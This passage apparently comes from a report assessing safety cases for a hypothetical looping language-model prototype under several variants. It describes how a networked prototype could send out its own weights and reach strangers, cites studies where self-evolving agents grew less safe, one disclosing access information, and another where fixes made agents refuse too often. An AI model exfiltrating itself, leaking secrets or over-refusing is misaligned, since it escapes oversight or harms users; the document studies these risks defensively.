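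The physical arrangements would also have to change. The eight-chip server that needs 36 days for 10^22 operations would need almost 100 years for 10^25, so the developer would move to a data centre with thousands of chips and many connections. The developer would probably also drop its limit on model size, because a billion-parameter model making ten passes per token would need about 170 trillion tokens of text to use the whole budget. The Chinchilla estimates suggest roughly 300 billion parameters for an ordinary model with that budget.

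The prototype's results could repair part of the case. If looping were only twice as efficient at every size tested, 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^25, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's figure. But the developer would be extrapolating from 1 billion parameters to about 300 billion, and Lourie and colleagues could predict reliably over only about a factor of ten. Effective compute would also be too simple a measure for a margin this narrow, because the model might be much better at finding software flaws than it is on average.

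The developer would first need to build at least one intermediate model, with its own safety case. Even then, an argument from inability would probably not be enough, and the alternatives require either a way to read the looping state or reliable evidence that the model behaves well. Neither exists, so the developer should not go ahead with the larger model.

### The small model with internet access

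A network connection doesn't make the prototype larger, so the inability claim still holds at first, but the containment claim fails immediately. A thief or the prototype itself could send the 2 gigabytes of weights over a 100-megabit connection in under three minutes. The prototype could look up the security and biology material that the developer removed from its data, and its messages could reach strangers before any of the five staff had read them. The timer would still cut the power after an hour, but that would be far too late to prevent any of this.

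A supporter of the experiment could reply that anyone can connect a stronger downloadable model to the internet today. This is a good reason to expect little harm, but it makes the whole case depend on the forecast. The earlier guesses were a 1 in 20 chance that the forecast is wrong and a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm if it is, which together give a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. Small runs that caught nine out of ten bad forecasts would reduce this to 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the ceiling. Twelve weeks of tests on a new design could not justify enough confidence to bring the estimate down to the ceiling.

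The live connection should not go ahead. The developer could learn many of the same things from web pages filtered in the same way as the training data and stored on a drive in the locked room. The program that searches those pages would be a new tool, so it would need its own test stage.

### A version that keeps learning while it runs

If the prototype changes its own weights during a run, results from early in the run may not apply later. Experiments with ordinary language models give good reason to worry about this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that every model it tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, and that the decline accumulated step by step. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline over as many as 800 updates, even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Giving the agents examples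 of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too often.

The problem can arise even when the weights stay the same. *SEABench* (2026) studied agents that update the software and settings around a model. In one example, such an agent disclosed access information that a matching agent that made no such updates kept private.

Checking each update before accepting it may not be a reliable fix. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that such checks agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats it as an open question whether protections that work at one checkpoint survive a long series of varied updates.

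The prototype's safety case depends heavily on how long its learning lasts. An eight-chip server can perform about 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations in an hour, roughly a thousandth of the training budget. If each run builds on the last, twelve weeks of continuous learning could use 2.3 × 10^22 operations, more than twice the original limit. The limits claim would then fail, and the inability claim might eventually fail too. The stopping claim would also fail, because a dangerous ability could develop between two reviews.

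The developer can repair the case by loading the original weights from a read-only drive before each run, so that nothing the prototype learns lasts longer than an hour. Staff would give the same tasks to a frozen copy and compare the two, as *SEABench* does with its paired agents. They would also have to filter whatever the prototype learns from, since an hour is long enough to train on about 190 million tokens ten times over.

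These conditions could justify short experiments, but not a version that keeps what it learns. For systems that change continually, Lee and colleagues require a controlled process for updates, a comparison with the previous version and measurements with limits set in advance. Reviewers would not have time to do this for a model that updates itself many times an hour, so that version should not go ahead.

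### Early tests that beat the forecast

Suppose the developer trains a looping model and an ordinary one with 10^20 operations each. The developer forecast that the looping model would be at most 10 times as efficient at this size, but it turns out to be 100 times as efficient. If its advantage roughly triples with every tenfold increase in compute, as in the developer's worst case, the full prototype would be 1,000 times as efficient, equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 10^25 operations. Allowing another factor of ten for abilities that testers failed to bring out gives 10^26, a fifth of Grok 4's figure.

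The inability claim fails. The sandbox needs new tests with stronger attackers, and the rules for reading the output need to be reviewed, because the text may be more persuasive than anyone planned for. The limits and weights claims still hold, although theft of the weights would now be much more serious. The stopping claim also holds, provided the developer does stop.

The developer should first look for a mistake. A badly tuned ordinary model would make the loop look better than it is, as would test questions that leaked into the training data. An outside reviewer should therefore repeat the comparison with different settings and fresh questions. If the advantage shrinks to what the developer had forecast, the original case can continue with corrected figures.

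If the advantage is real, the safer choice is to stay at 10^20 operations until reviewers understand where it comes from. The developer could instead train further but try to stay below the equivalent of 10^24 operations. On the same trend, the prototype would reach that level at about 2 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of the planned budget. But this estimate is also a forecast, and the previous forecast for this design was wrong.

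The full training run should not go ahead under this case. The outside panel would also have to decide who may hear about the comparison, since knowing the result could be enough to make the design spread.
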